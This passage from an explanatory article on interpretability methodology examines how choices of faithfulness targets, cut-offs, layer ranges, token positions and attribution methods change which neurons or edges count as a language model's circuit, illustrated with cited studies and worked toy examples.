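| Top 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Top 50 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| Top 200 | 3.4 | 1.14 |
| All | 3.0 | 1 |

The circuit of 200 neurons has a faithfulness above 1 because it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the ablated neurons include some that work against the right answer. A ranking by signed score puts those neurons last, so faithfulness can rise above 1 and then fall back to 1 as they are added. A circuit at 1.14 is as far from matching the full model as one at 0.86. A ranking by absolute score may add neurons that work against the right answer early, which can push faithfulness below 0.

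The faithfulness scale also depends on the ablation method. If counterfactual ablation of every unit reproduces the alternative input's logit difference of −2.0, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.3 has a faithfulness of 4.3/5, or 0.86, instead of 0.75. The circuit would then meet an 85 per cent target only on the counterfactual scale.

The measured share of behaviour a circuit keeps also depends on how researchers average across input pairs. Suppose the full model is 5.0 points above the empty circuit on one pair and 0.5 points above it on another, and the circuit recovers 4.0 and 1.0 points. The two ratios are 0.8 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.4. Dividing the total recovered by the total available gives 5.0/5.5, or 0.91. Arora and colleagues divide the totals, while Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, average the ratios.

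Punzo and colleagues looked for the edges that lead a model to predict an animate or an inanimate noun. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". In a variant with named entities as the answers, their circuits for four models had faithfulness values of 1.02, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.54. The circuit with a value of 1.54 got 95 per cent of the pairs right, while the full model got all of them right, so the high value doesn't mean it performs the task better. A few pairs with small denominators may have raised the average.

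### About two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues drew faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence patterns from an existing benchmark. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). In another, a second noun comes between them ("The secretaries near the cars"), and the other two contain relative clauses. For each pattern, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation.

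With relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. This count covers only MLP neurons, and the attention heads kept working normally. The paper's abstract gives a figure of the same order, roughly 10², for the number needed to control the behaviour. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so 200 is about 0.04 per cent of them. The main cut-off in Han and colleagues, 0.1 per cent, would select 459, more than twice as many as seem to be needed for agreement.

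The number of neurons needed depends on where in the MLP block researchers read them. Arora and colleagues drew the same curves for coordinates of the block's output, after the down-projection, and needed about 100 times as many of these as hidden units for similar faithfulness. The hidden units' scores are more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few units account for much of the total, which helps to explain the difference. The factor was again about 100 in Gemma 2 2B, and the 9-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

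The comparison with sparse-autoencoder features depends on the scoring method. Arora and colleagues first used a version of integrated gradients that moves each neuron's activation in ten steps from its value on the alternative input to its value on the original. With these scores, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits to be equally faithful. With relevance patching, they no longer had to be larger, even though the method needs one backward pass instead of ten. Relevance patching helped the features of MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those of the residual stream. Part of the features' advantage under integrated gradients therefore came from a poor ranking of the neurons.

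If anything, the way nodes are counted favours feature circuits over neuron circuits. Arora and colleagues count the part of the activations that an autoencoder misses as a single node, even though it is a whole vector and each neuron is one number. This node enters a feature circuit if its score is high enough.

They also scored neurons without alternative inputs, multiplying each activation by its gradient instead of using the difference between two activations. This matters for behaviours where nobody can write neat pairs of inputs. Circuits of hidden units could again be far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and relevance patching again beat integrated gradients. Both results held whether they replaced the other neurons with averages or with zeros.

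### The cut-offs in one paper

Arora and colleagues use a different cut-off for each purpose.

| Experiment | Cut-off | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness on agreement | Minimum score, varied across the curve | Circuit size and faithfulness; about 200 neurons are nearly enough for 1 |
| Describing the neurons for one sentence pattern | Top 500 nodes | How many weakly scored neurons there are to interpret |
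| Edges between neurons | Top 1,000 neurons, then a varying number of edges | Which edges can enter at all, then faithfulness |
| Capital cities | Score of at least 0.5 per cent of the summed top five logits | Which neurons are available for interpretation |

In the 500-node circuit, a neuron counts as a separate node at each position, so a cut-off can keep it at some positions and drop it at others. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12,056 of layer 19 has a score of 0.151 at the subject, 0.037 at the preposition and 0.091 at the last noun. It counts as three nodes with a minimum score of 0.03, two with 0.05 and one with 0.1. Raising the cut-off therefore reduces the number of nodes faster than the number of distinct neurons.

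The first cut-off in the edge experiment limits the computation by keeping only 1,000 neurons, which already have up to about 500,000 possible connections. No later choice of edges can bring back a neuron excluded at this stage. Arora and colleagues then kept the strongest edges and dropped any neuron left without an incoming or an outgoing edge. About 100,000 edges gave a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent, so identifying which 200 neurons matter is much easier than identifying how they are connected.

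In the capital-city study, Arora and colleagues examined what the neurons do rather than how few are enough. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers hand-picked 23 of the 257 neurons that passed the cut-off because those neurons' automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted the 23 into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They also manually excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions.

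To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each by a factor between −4 and 4. Changing five of the six groups this way changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer in the expected way, but they don't test whether the 23 neurons, or the 257, could produce it without the rest. Because the minimum stayed at 0.5 per cent throughout, the results don't show which of the 23 a stricter cut would have removed.

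### Two models that change places

The faithfulness target sets the point on the curve at which circuit size is measured, and the choice of target can decide which of two models appears to have the smaller circuit. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), selecting edges instead of neurons. Both versions started from the published model and trained on the same further billion tokens, one normally and the other with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly shifts the token embeddings to make the model's predictions worse, and the model learns to predict well despite the shifts. Both versions got more than 99 per cent of the IOI prompts right.

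The adversarially trained model had simpler internal representations by several measures. For example, it had 1,196 active sparse-autoencoder features at the relevant positions in the prompts, compared with 1,612 in the standard model. Elimadi tested whether its circuit was also smaller by recording the smallest number of edges at which each model reached each of five targets.

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
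|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit when the faithfulness threshold is 70 per cent, but at 95 per cent it needs eight times as many edges as the other model.

| Edges kept | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
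| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's curve rises earlier but then flattens, gaining only 0.04 between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. Where a curve is flat, a small change in the target greatly changes the circuit's size. Going by the rounded values, raising the target from 87 to 91 per cent would make the circuit eight times as large.

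The adversarially trained model's curve also dips, from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. Elimadi records the first size that reaches the target. If the target also had to hold at all larger sizes, this model would need 8,000 edges to reach 95 per cent, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold. The first size that reaches the target can also be misleading because a small circuit sometimes gets there only when its errors cancel out.

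The tested sizes also roughly double each time, so a figure of 1,000 edges means that 512 were too few and 1,000 were enough. The ties at 80 and 85 per cent could therefore hide a difference of nearly twofold. If the curves rise steadily between the tested sizes, the gap could be about two to eight times at 90 per cent and about four to sixteen times at 95 per cent.

Elimadi argues that a set of edges that keeps less than 85 per cent of the behaviour doesn't count as a circuit, so the standard model's lead at 70 per cent only compares fragments of circuits. On this view the ranking doesn't reverse, because the models tie at 85 per cent and the adversarially trained one leads above that. Punzo and colleagues also use 85 per cent as their target, but no property of the models determines that figure.

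Further runs support the comparison better at high percentages than at low ones. Elimadi trained six adversarial versions with different settings, and all of them needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90 and 95 per cent. The adversarially trained model in a second pair, trained on a different corpus, also needed fewer edges than its standard counterpart at those levels. At 70 per cent, however, the second pair gave the opposite result from the first, as the standard model needed 1,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 512. Each figure comes from a single run on 200 prompts, without resampling, so a difference of one step on the grid is weak evidence in either direction.

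### Scoring the whole curve

One way to avoid choosing a target is to score the entire curve. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), does this so that a threshold doesn't influence comparisons between circuit-finding methods. It measures faithfulness with 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the model's edges, joins the points with straight lines and calculates two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and is ideally 0.

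The two scores treat faithfulness above 1 differently. If faithfulness were 1.2 over half of the range and 0.8 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as for a circuit that matched the model everywhere, but CMD would be 0.2. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding parts that help the model perform a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including what works against the right answer. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that gives high absolute scores to components that work against the right answer will include them early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD.

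The benchmark puts different kinds of circuit on one axis by counting a node as all of its outgoing edges and a neuron as a correspondingly small fraction of its block's edges. Node circuits do badly under this count. For IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching with counterfactual inputs had a CMD of 0.03 when it selected edges and 0.38 when it selected nodes.

The area under the faithfulness curve gives large circuits far more weight than small ones when the size axis is linear. Half of the benchmark's axis lies between the last two sizes, 50 and 100 per cent, and only a hundredth lies below 1 per cent. Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the edges, while method B's have a faithfulness of 0 up to 0.5 per cent and 1 from 1 per cent onwards.

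| | Faithfulness at 0.1% | Faithfulness at 1% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.075 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

Method B does better on both scores, but only method A gives a very small circuit that works. The 200 agreement neurons in Arora and colleagues are 0.04 per cent of the model's MLP neurons, so a grid starting at 0.1 per cent of neurons would miss that part of the curve.

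The spacing of the tested sizes also affects what counts as a poor score. Random circuits in the benchmark had CMD values between 0.68 and 0.75. A method with zero faithfulness at every size up to 50 per cent would score 0.75, because the score is calculated as if faithfulness rose in a straight line from 0 at 50 per cent to 1 at 100 per cent, although no circuits between those sizes were tested. Mueller and colleagues note that the best and worst possible scores for a real model are unknown. They therefore also trained a model with a known circuit and checked how well each method's ranking separated the true edges from the others.

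Elimadi's curves show that the choice of axis scale can matter as much as the choice of target. With circuit size on a logarithmic axis, the area under the curve is 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. The maximum is about 10.4, not 1, because the area is not rescaled. The standard model's lead comes entirely from circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges. On a linear axis, which the benchmark uses, the same published values give about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one, so the order reverses. Elimadi uses the area only to describe partial recovery, not to measure circuit size.

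Averaging the areas over tasks hides further differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that relevance patching had an average CMD of 0.08 over the benchmark's tasks, the same as edge attribution patching without integrated gradients. Two versions with integrated gradients did worse (0.10 and 0.16). On school science questions, relevance patching did better than the version without integrated gradients on the harder set (0.15 against 0.18) but worse on the easier one (0.15 against 0.11). These circuits connect attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the scores don't show how the methods compare on neurons.

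### Backups, bottlenecks and two different cut-offs

Neither a faithfulness target nor the area under the faithfulness curve shows what happens when researchers remove the circuit. Suppose two neurons, A and B, can each raise the logit difference from 0 to 3.0 on their own, and activating both raises it no further. Ablating only B leaves the difference at 3.0, so A alone has a faithfulness of 1. Ablating only A also leaves it at 3.0, because B is still active. Either neuron alone therefore passes the sufficiency test, but a circuit must contain both to pass the necessity test.

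In the opposite arrangement, A and B must both be active to produce the 3.0, so removing either one destroys the behaviour and neither is sufficient alone. In a third arrangement, their contributions add up, say 2.0 from A and 1.0 from B. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates.

| Arrangement | Logit difference with only A kept | With only A removed | Needed to keep all 3.0 | Needed to remove all 3.0 |
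|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 3.0 | 3.0 | One neuron | Both |
| Both are required (AND) | 0 | 0 | Both | One neuron |
| Contributions add up (ADDER) | 2.0 | 1.0 | Both | Both |

Backups also distort the ranking. If a researcher patches the alternative value of A into the original run, B still produces the answer and A's measured effect is zero. The same happens with B, so both neurons rank at the bottom even though the answer depends on at least one of them. Patching in the other direction finds them, because restoring either neuron in a run on the alternative input raises the logit difference to 3.0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* compares edge circuits found by patching in one direction with circuits that combine both. The one-directional circuits miss some backups, so they perform worse in removal tests.

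*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines completeness in a way that covers such cases. A part is relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model, and a complete circuit contains all relevant parts. Neuron B is relevant because it affects the behaviour once A is ablated. Applying the definition in full would mean checking every combination of ablations, which is impossible for thousands of neurons. The paper also notes that the whole model is always both necessary and sufficient, so the two tests favour a small circuit only if researchers also require the circuit to leave out irrelevant parts.

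The two cut-offs sometimes coincide. On subject–verb agreement, the roughly 200 neurons that gave nearly perfect faithfulness also gave nearly perfect completeness, meaning that little of the behaviour remained when Arora and colleagues ablated them. The model is therefore unlikely to have major backups for this task outside the circuit, at least among its MLP neurons.

For animacy, disrupting the behaviour takes far fewer edges than reproducing it. Punzo and colleagues needed 1.74 per cent of the edges to reach 85 per cent faithfulness in Qwen 3 4B, and between 7 and 13 per cent in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. Removing random sets of edges, or other groups of 20 from the ranking, did not do comparable damage. When Punzo and colleagues deleted the top 20 edges, or the whole circuit, and repeated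 the search, they found no strong backup.

This pattern resembles the AND case. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP block, which contributes little to the answer directly but prepares information for later blocks. Cutting this connection removes information that everything downstream needs, but keeping it doesn't help unless the later blocks are kept too. Twenty edges could therefore be enough for a researcher who wants to disable the behaviour, but reproducing it would require the much larger set.

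A circuit that is sufficient on the inputs used to find it may not be sufficient on others. Punzo and colleagues tested their 85 per cent circuits on sentences from another dataset, with the same animate and inanimate nouns as possible answers. The circuit from Qwen 3 4B, by far the smallest as a share of its model's edges, got 33 per cent right, while the full model got 84 per cent. The other three circuits still performed well, scoring between 70 and 95 per cent. Punzo and colleagues suggest that the small circuit may be more sensitive to a change of data. With only four models, size is one of several possible explanations. Repeating the test with a larger Qwen circuit, found using a stricter faithfulness target, would check this explanation directly.

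## Which layers are searched and ablated

Every cut-off applies to a pool of neurons, and the pool depends on which layers the researchers include. Han and colleagues and Li and Subramani rank the neurons of all layers together, whereas *Darkness Visible* took its top 20 neurons from a single layer. A phrase such as "the upper layers" can refer to the layers in which researchers compute scores, the layers from which they select neurons for the circuit, or the layers in which they ablate. A single study could use a different range for each, for example by scoring all 40 layers of Mistral-Small-24B, selecting neurons only from the upper 20 and ablating only those in the last 10.

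### Widening the search

Nine invented neurons in three layers show how the range affects selection.

| Layer | Scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.6 |

Scoring an extra layer doesn't change the scores in the others, because each gradient already includes the effect of everything between the neuron and the answer. It can still change the circuit if the cut-off is relative. Suppose a researcher draws members only from layers 1 and 2 and keeps neurons with at least half of the highest score. If she scores only those two layers, the highest score is 0.9, so the minimum is 0.45 and three neurons pass. If she also scores layer 3, the highest score is 1.5, so the minimum rises to 0.75 and only two pass.

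The next table lets the circuit draw members from every layer that the researcher scores.

| Rule | Layers 1 and 2 | Layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top three overall | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |
| Top third overall | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |
| Top one in each layer | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 1.5 |
| Score of at least 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 1.5, 1.2 |

Under a global quota, neurons from the new layer can push out neurons that were already in the circuit. If the quota is k neurons, a neuron originally ranked r stays only if at most k − r of the added neurons outrank it. A percentage quota reduces this effect because the quota grows with the pool. It can even let in more neurons from the layers already searched. If all the scores in layer 3 were below 0.1, the top third of all nine neurons would be those scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so widening the search would add another neuron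 from layer 2.

If the cut-off is a fixed number of neurons per layer, searching more layers never removes a neuron already selected, but makes the circuit larger. At 33 neurons per layer, searching half of Mistral-Small-24B's layers gives 660 neurons and searching all of them gives 1,320. If ablating the larger circuit does more damage, the reason could be that it covers more layers or that it has more neurons.

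"The top 0.1 per cent" is also ambiguous when the search covers only part of a model. In the upper 20 layers of Mistral-Small-24B, it means 655 neurons if the percentage refers to the layers searched, and 1,311 (0.2 per cent of the neurons searched) if it refers to the whole model.

### A chain of two neurons

Scores from different layers can't just be added together, because early neurons feed later ones. For example, a late neuron L might copy an early neuron E, with the logit difference equal to L's activation and E affecting the answer only through L. Both neurons have activation 1 on the original input and 0 on the alternative input. Each has an activation difference of 1 and a gradient of 1, so each scores 1. The scores sum to 2, but the logit difference changes by only 1 between the two inputs.

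| Intervention on the original run | E | L | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch E and let L respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch E and hold L at its original value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores sum to 2, but patching both neurons changes the answer by only 1. Patching E already brings L down to 0, so overwriting L has no further effect. In a chain of ten such neurons in ten layers, the scores would sum to 10 and the joint effect would still be 1. The total attribution in a band of layers therefore doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the band accounts for. This problem doesn't arise within a single layer, because MLP neurons in the same layer can't feed into one another. Their scores add up to their joint effect as far as the linear approximation holds.

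For a linear model, the joint effect of patching a set of neurons is

**joint effect = sum over the set of (activation difference × gradient along paths that avoid the rest of the set)**

In the chain, every path from E to the answer runs through L, so E contributes 0 and L contributes 1. If E also added half of its activation directly to the answer, E would score 1.5 and L would score 1. Those scores sum to 2.5, but the joint effect would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

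The chain also shows why researchers cannot divide a behaviour among bands of layers by ablating one band at a time. If they split the ten-neuron chain into a lower and an upper half, ablating either half removes the whole effect, so the two drops add up to twice the whole effect. Ablating the lower half first and then both halves would suggest that the upper half contributes nothing, even though the answer depends entirely on it.

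The last row of the table measures a different effect. Ablating E while L can respond measures E's total effect, including everything later layers do with its signal. If L is held fixed, the ablation measures only the effect that bypasses L, which is zero here. A study that ablates early layers while holding later activations at their original values can therefore find almost no effect from neurons that the answer depends on.

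Sufficiency tests raise a similar issue. If the circuit contains only L and the researcher ablates E, L has no signal to copy and faithfulness is 0. If she instead holds L at its original value, faithfulness is 1. To test a circuit limited to late layers, researchers must either leave the early layers intact or hold the circuit's activations fixed, and the result depends on which they choose.

Neurons in a chain also take up separate places in a global ranking, so the highest-scoring set of a given size is not necessarily the set whose ablation does the most damage. Suppose a third neuron contributes 0.9 to the answer independently of E and L. A quota of two selects E and L, whose joint effect is 1, while L and the third neuron would have a joint effect of 1.9.

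### Windows of adjacent layers

Researchers who study whole MLP blocks have long intervened on several layers at once. In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for the layers where a model recalls facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower"), restored the original MLP activations in a window of adjacent layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They moved the window through the model and found the most recovery in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

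Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, re-examined this result with 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise and a window of five layers, they found a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one ("The Colosseum") instead of adding noise, the peak was hardly visible. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms by giving its layers unnatural inputs, but they don't dismiss the noise results. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak.

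Zhang and Nanda also compared restoring a window of layers together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Restoring the window gave a more pronounced peak, typically at least 20 per cent higher. In the two-neuron chain, the joint effect would be smaller than the sum, because restoring both neurons recovers 1 while the separate effects sum to 2. So around the peak, the layers must reinforce one another enough to outweigh any double counting. This could happen if later layers use the information about the subject only when several MLP blocks have contributed to it, as in the arrangement where both neurons are required.

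A peak for a window of layers shows that the group matters, but not which of its layers do. A single responsible layer would raise the result for all five windows that contain it. A peak also does not establish where to edit the model's weights to change a fact. Li and Subramani cite later work by Hase and colleagues, which found that causal localisation does not translate straightforwardly into successful editing.

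### Later layers that compensate

When layers reinforce each other, ablating them together has a larger effect than separate ablations suggest, and when other layers compensate, ablating a single layer understates its contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer made up for some of the loss. The paper also describes late MLP layers that lower the logit of the model's most probable token. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Ablating one layer affected only a few later ones, so a study's results can depend heavily on whether it also ablates those layers or holds them fixed.

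Suppose a neuron L adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later neuron C subtracts a quarter of whatever L adds, so the logit difference is 4 − 1, or 3. If a researcher sets L to 0 and lets C respond, C stops subtracting and the logit difference falls to 0, a drop of 3. If she holds C at its original value, the logit difference falls to −1, a drop of 4. The smaller drop when C responds looks like repair by C, although C was only cancelling part of L's effect from the start.

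According to the summary in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda later attributed part of the compensation to normalisation, which rescales what remains in the residual stream, and part to a sparse set of "anti-erasure" neurons. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* itself argues that the opposition already exists in the model before ablation, as in the example with L and C. On indirect object identification, it found that all seven attention heads that responded to ablation as it predicted were such counterweights. The paper does not show how common counterweights are among neurons.

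The two kinds of compensation need different searches. If the alternative input brings L and C to 0, attribution patching gives L a score of 3, which already accounts for C's response, and gives C a score of −1. A rule that admits only positive scores therefore excludes C. Backups can score zero in the untouched model, so finding them may require removing the first set and searching again, as in the test by Punzo and colleagues. Gong and colleagues, whose work is also summarised in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, search this way for components whose ablation does more damage once the primary set is gone.

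### The token at which researchers score

Which layers the selected neurons come from also depends on where in the prompt researchers score them. An early neuron that detects plural nouns might score highly at "keys" but zero at the last token of "The keys on the table". Li and Subramani could select this neuron because they sum scores over positions, whereas Han and colleagues could not because they score only the last token.

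Scoring only at the last token favours layers where the model assembles its answer over those that process the inputs earlier in the prompt. For arithmetic, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that early MLP layers process the numbers and the operator at their own positions. Attention heads then carry this information to the last token, where middle and late MLP layers combine it and produce the answer. A sparse subset of neurons in those middle and late layers was enough for maximal faithfulness. The paper describes many of them as "heuristic" neurons, each supporting the answers to certain kinds of problem. Ablating the heuristic neurons associated with a prompt reduced accuracy more than ablating an equal number of random neurons.

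Han and colleagues' results agree with the second half of this account. In all four domains, the top 0.1 per cent of neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers, where the domains use largely different neurons. Their method can't test the first half because it doesn't score neurons at the positions of the numbers.

Language is the only domain that also has a substantial number of selected neurons in the early layers. Han and colleagues interpret this as a processing hierarchy in which the model first parses the sentence and then reasons about it. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the pattern. In their examples for three of the eight language tasks, the word that differs between the two inputs comes directly before the answer, as in "Grace noticed that" and "Grace noticed those", so even the earliest layers receive different inputs at the last token. The addition prompts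 end in "=" or "equals" in both versions, so early neurons at that position have nearly the same activations and score close to zero, regardless of what they contribute at other positions.

Another language task can help check this, because in "this bad dish" and "these bad dishes" an adjective comes between the differing word ("this" or "these") and the answer ("dish" or "dishes"). If the early neurons disappear in this task but remain in the version without an adjective, their presence reflects the position of the differing word. If they appear equally in both versions, the hierarchy is the more likely explanation. Scoring all the tasks at every position would be a broader test.

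Researchers also choose which token positions to ablate, and Han and colleagues do not state which they used. Under counterfactual ablation, replacing activations before the first word that differs between the two inputs has no effect, because the activations there are identical. From that word onwards, replacing a neuron's activation at every position can impair the model more than replacing it only at the last token, where the neuron was scored.

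### Depth profiles under two scoring methods

Li and Subramani compared the depth of their circuits for every combination of five models and six tasks. At K = 10 and P = 50, most circuits lie in the later layers, but EAP-IG draws more from early layers than RelP does. In nearly every combination, the component circuits from EAP-IG are the earliest, the component circuits from RelP are the latest, and the neuron circuits fall between them. The neuron circuit is earlier than the component circuit in three of the 30 EAP-IG comparisons, two of which are Addition in the two Llama models.

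Both methods sum over token positions, so the choice of position cannot explain why they differ, but the treatment of attention might. RelP holds attention patterns constant, so a neuron's score leaves out its effect on which words later heads attend to. Because an early neuron has more attention layers above it, its score could leave out more. Li and Subramani did not test this explanation.

In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG component circuits are spread fairly evenly over the layers. Their cumulative depth curves differ from a perfectly even spread by 0.15 and 0.11 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 for the Llama and Qwen models. This evenness is weak evidence of where the computation happens, because these circuits include nearly every MLP block, and each layer has one.

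The cut-off itself changes the depth profile. For components scored with EAP-IG, circuits at K = 1 lie closer to the early layers than larger circuits do in every model, except on addition in the Gemma models, where the K = 1 circuit is mostly in the last few layers. As K rises, the circuits spread more evenly over the model. This has to happen eventually, because a circuit with every component has the same depth profile as the model. A statement that a task's circuit "lies in the early-to-middle layers" can therefore be true at 1 per cent and false at 30 per cent, so it is hard to compare across models unless the circuit's size is given.

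### Varying the range and the cut-off together

Few neuron studies vary both the layer range and the cut-off. Han and colleagues try four cut-offs and Li and Subramani try five values of K, but both always search every layer. Their results therefore cannot show whether a looser cut-off lowers selectivity because it adds weaker neurons or because it adds neurons from different layers. Researchers could separate these two effects by comparing circuits of the same size from several layer ranges, then repeating the comparison at other sizes.

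They would also need random controls from the same layers as each circuit. Li and Subramani match their random neurons to the circuit in number but not in depth, so the comparison can also reflect how much damage ablation does at different depths. That may vary, since Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP block of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. If ablating random early neurons does more damage than ablating random late ones, a control spread over all layers makes a circuit that lies mostly in late layers seem less necessary than it is.

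## Whether the same neurons are selected again

Two researchers can use the same model, task, layers and cut-off and still get different circuits, because they may average attribution scores over different samples of examples. Suppose a neuron's score varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1.0. Its average over 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.03. If the neuron's true average is 0.01 above a fixed cut-off, its measured average falls below it in about 38 per cent of samples. If the true average is 0.1 above, this happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand. Using four times as many examples reduces the failure rate in the first case only from 38 to 26 per cent.

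Sampling noise therefore mostly affects whether neurons near the cut-off are selected, and there are many such neurons when the cut-off falls where scores are nearly equal. Errors in the scoring formula and redundancy within the model can affect neurons anywhere in the ranking, and using more examples doesn't remove these effects. Most studies that measure changes in selection look at edges or attention heads, so their figures apply to neurons only indirectly.

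### The curvature that attribution patching leaves out

Attribution patching follows a straight line from the gradient at the original activation. If the true response bends, the next term of the Taylor series describes most of the error for small changes:

**change in the metric ≈ gradient × change in activation + ½ × curvature × (change in activation)²**

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. In the "keys" example, the patch changed neuron A's activation by 1.5. The estimated effect was 0.6 and the measured effect was 0.5. A curvature of about 0.09 would explain the gap, since ½ × 0.09 × 1.5² is about 0.1.

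*When Attribution Patching Lies* traces this error mainly to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than with no correction.

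The paper instead computes the network's curvature along the patch, which takes one extra backward pass per component. Correcting for this curvature can overshoot when the change is large, so a second version splits the patch into smaller steps and corrects each one. The study mostly scored attention heads. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Pythia is a family of open models that researchers often use for such comparisons.

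| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Five steps remove most of the error on indirect object identification (IOI) in two of the models, but on factual recall nearly four-fifths or more of the error remains. In Pythia-410M, one step doubles the error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* claims that one step reduces the error on heads by 72 to 90 per cent, but only one of the 14 combinations of model and task in its main table shows a reduction that large.

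Errors of this size can move a component across a cut-off. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranks 7th on IOI when measured with real patches. Attribution patching underestimates its effect more than fourfold and ranks it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would leave it out. The correction raises it to 12th, which is within the same cut-off.

For MLP neurons, the correction removed 56 to 67 per cent of the error when activations were read before the activation function, but only 2 to 7 per cent when they were read after it, just before the down-projection. The paper attributes the smaller reduction to a nearly linear response at that point. Ignoring curvature may therefore distort neuron rankings less than head rankings.

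The paper also divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, which for neuron A is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. In Pythia-410M, a limit of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the components. These included 89 per cent of the components with errors above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. The paper recommends correcting only the flagged components, but the score includes the curvature term, so computing it for every component takes as much work as correcting every component once. For a shortlist of neurons near the cut-off, the real patches that Kramár and colleagues use seem simpler, because each takes a single forward pass and gives the exact effect.

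### Two neurons that can replace each other

The correction treats each component separately. When researchers patch 200 neurons together, each of the 19,900 pairs can also interact, and the correction leaves these interactions out. For backups, the interaction can be the whole effect. The earlier OR gate, with its two interchangeable neurons A and B, is such a case. If their activations a and b are 1 on the original input and 0 on the alternative, a simple formula for it is:

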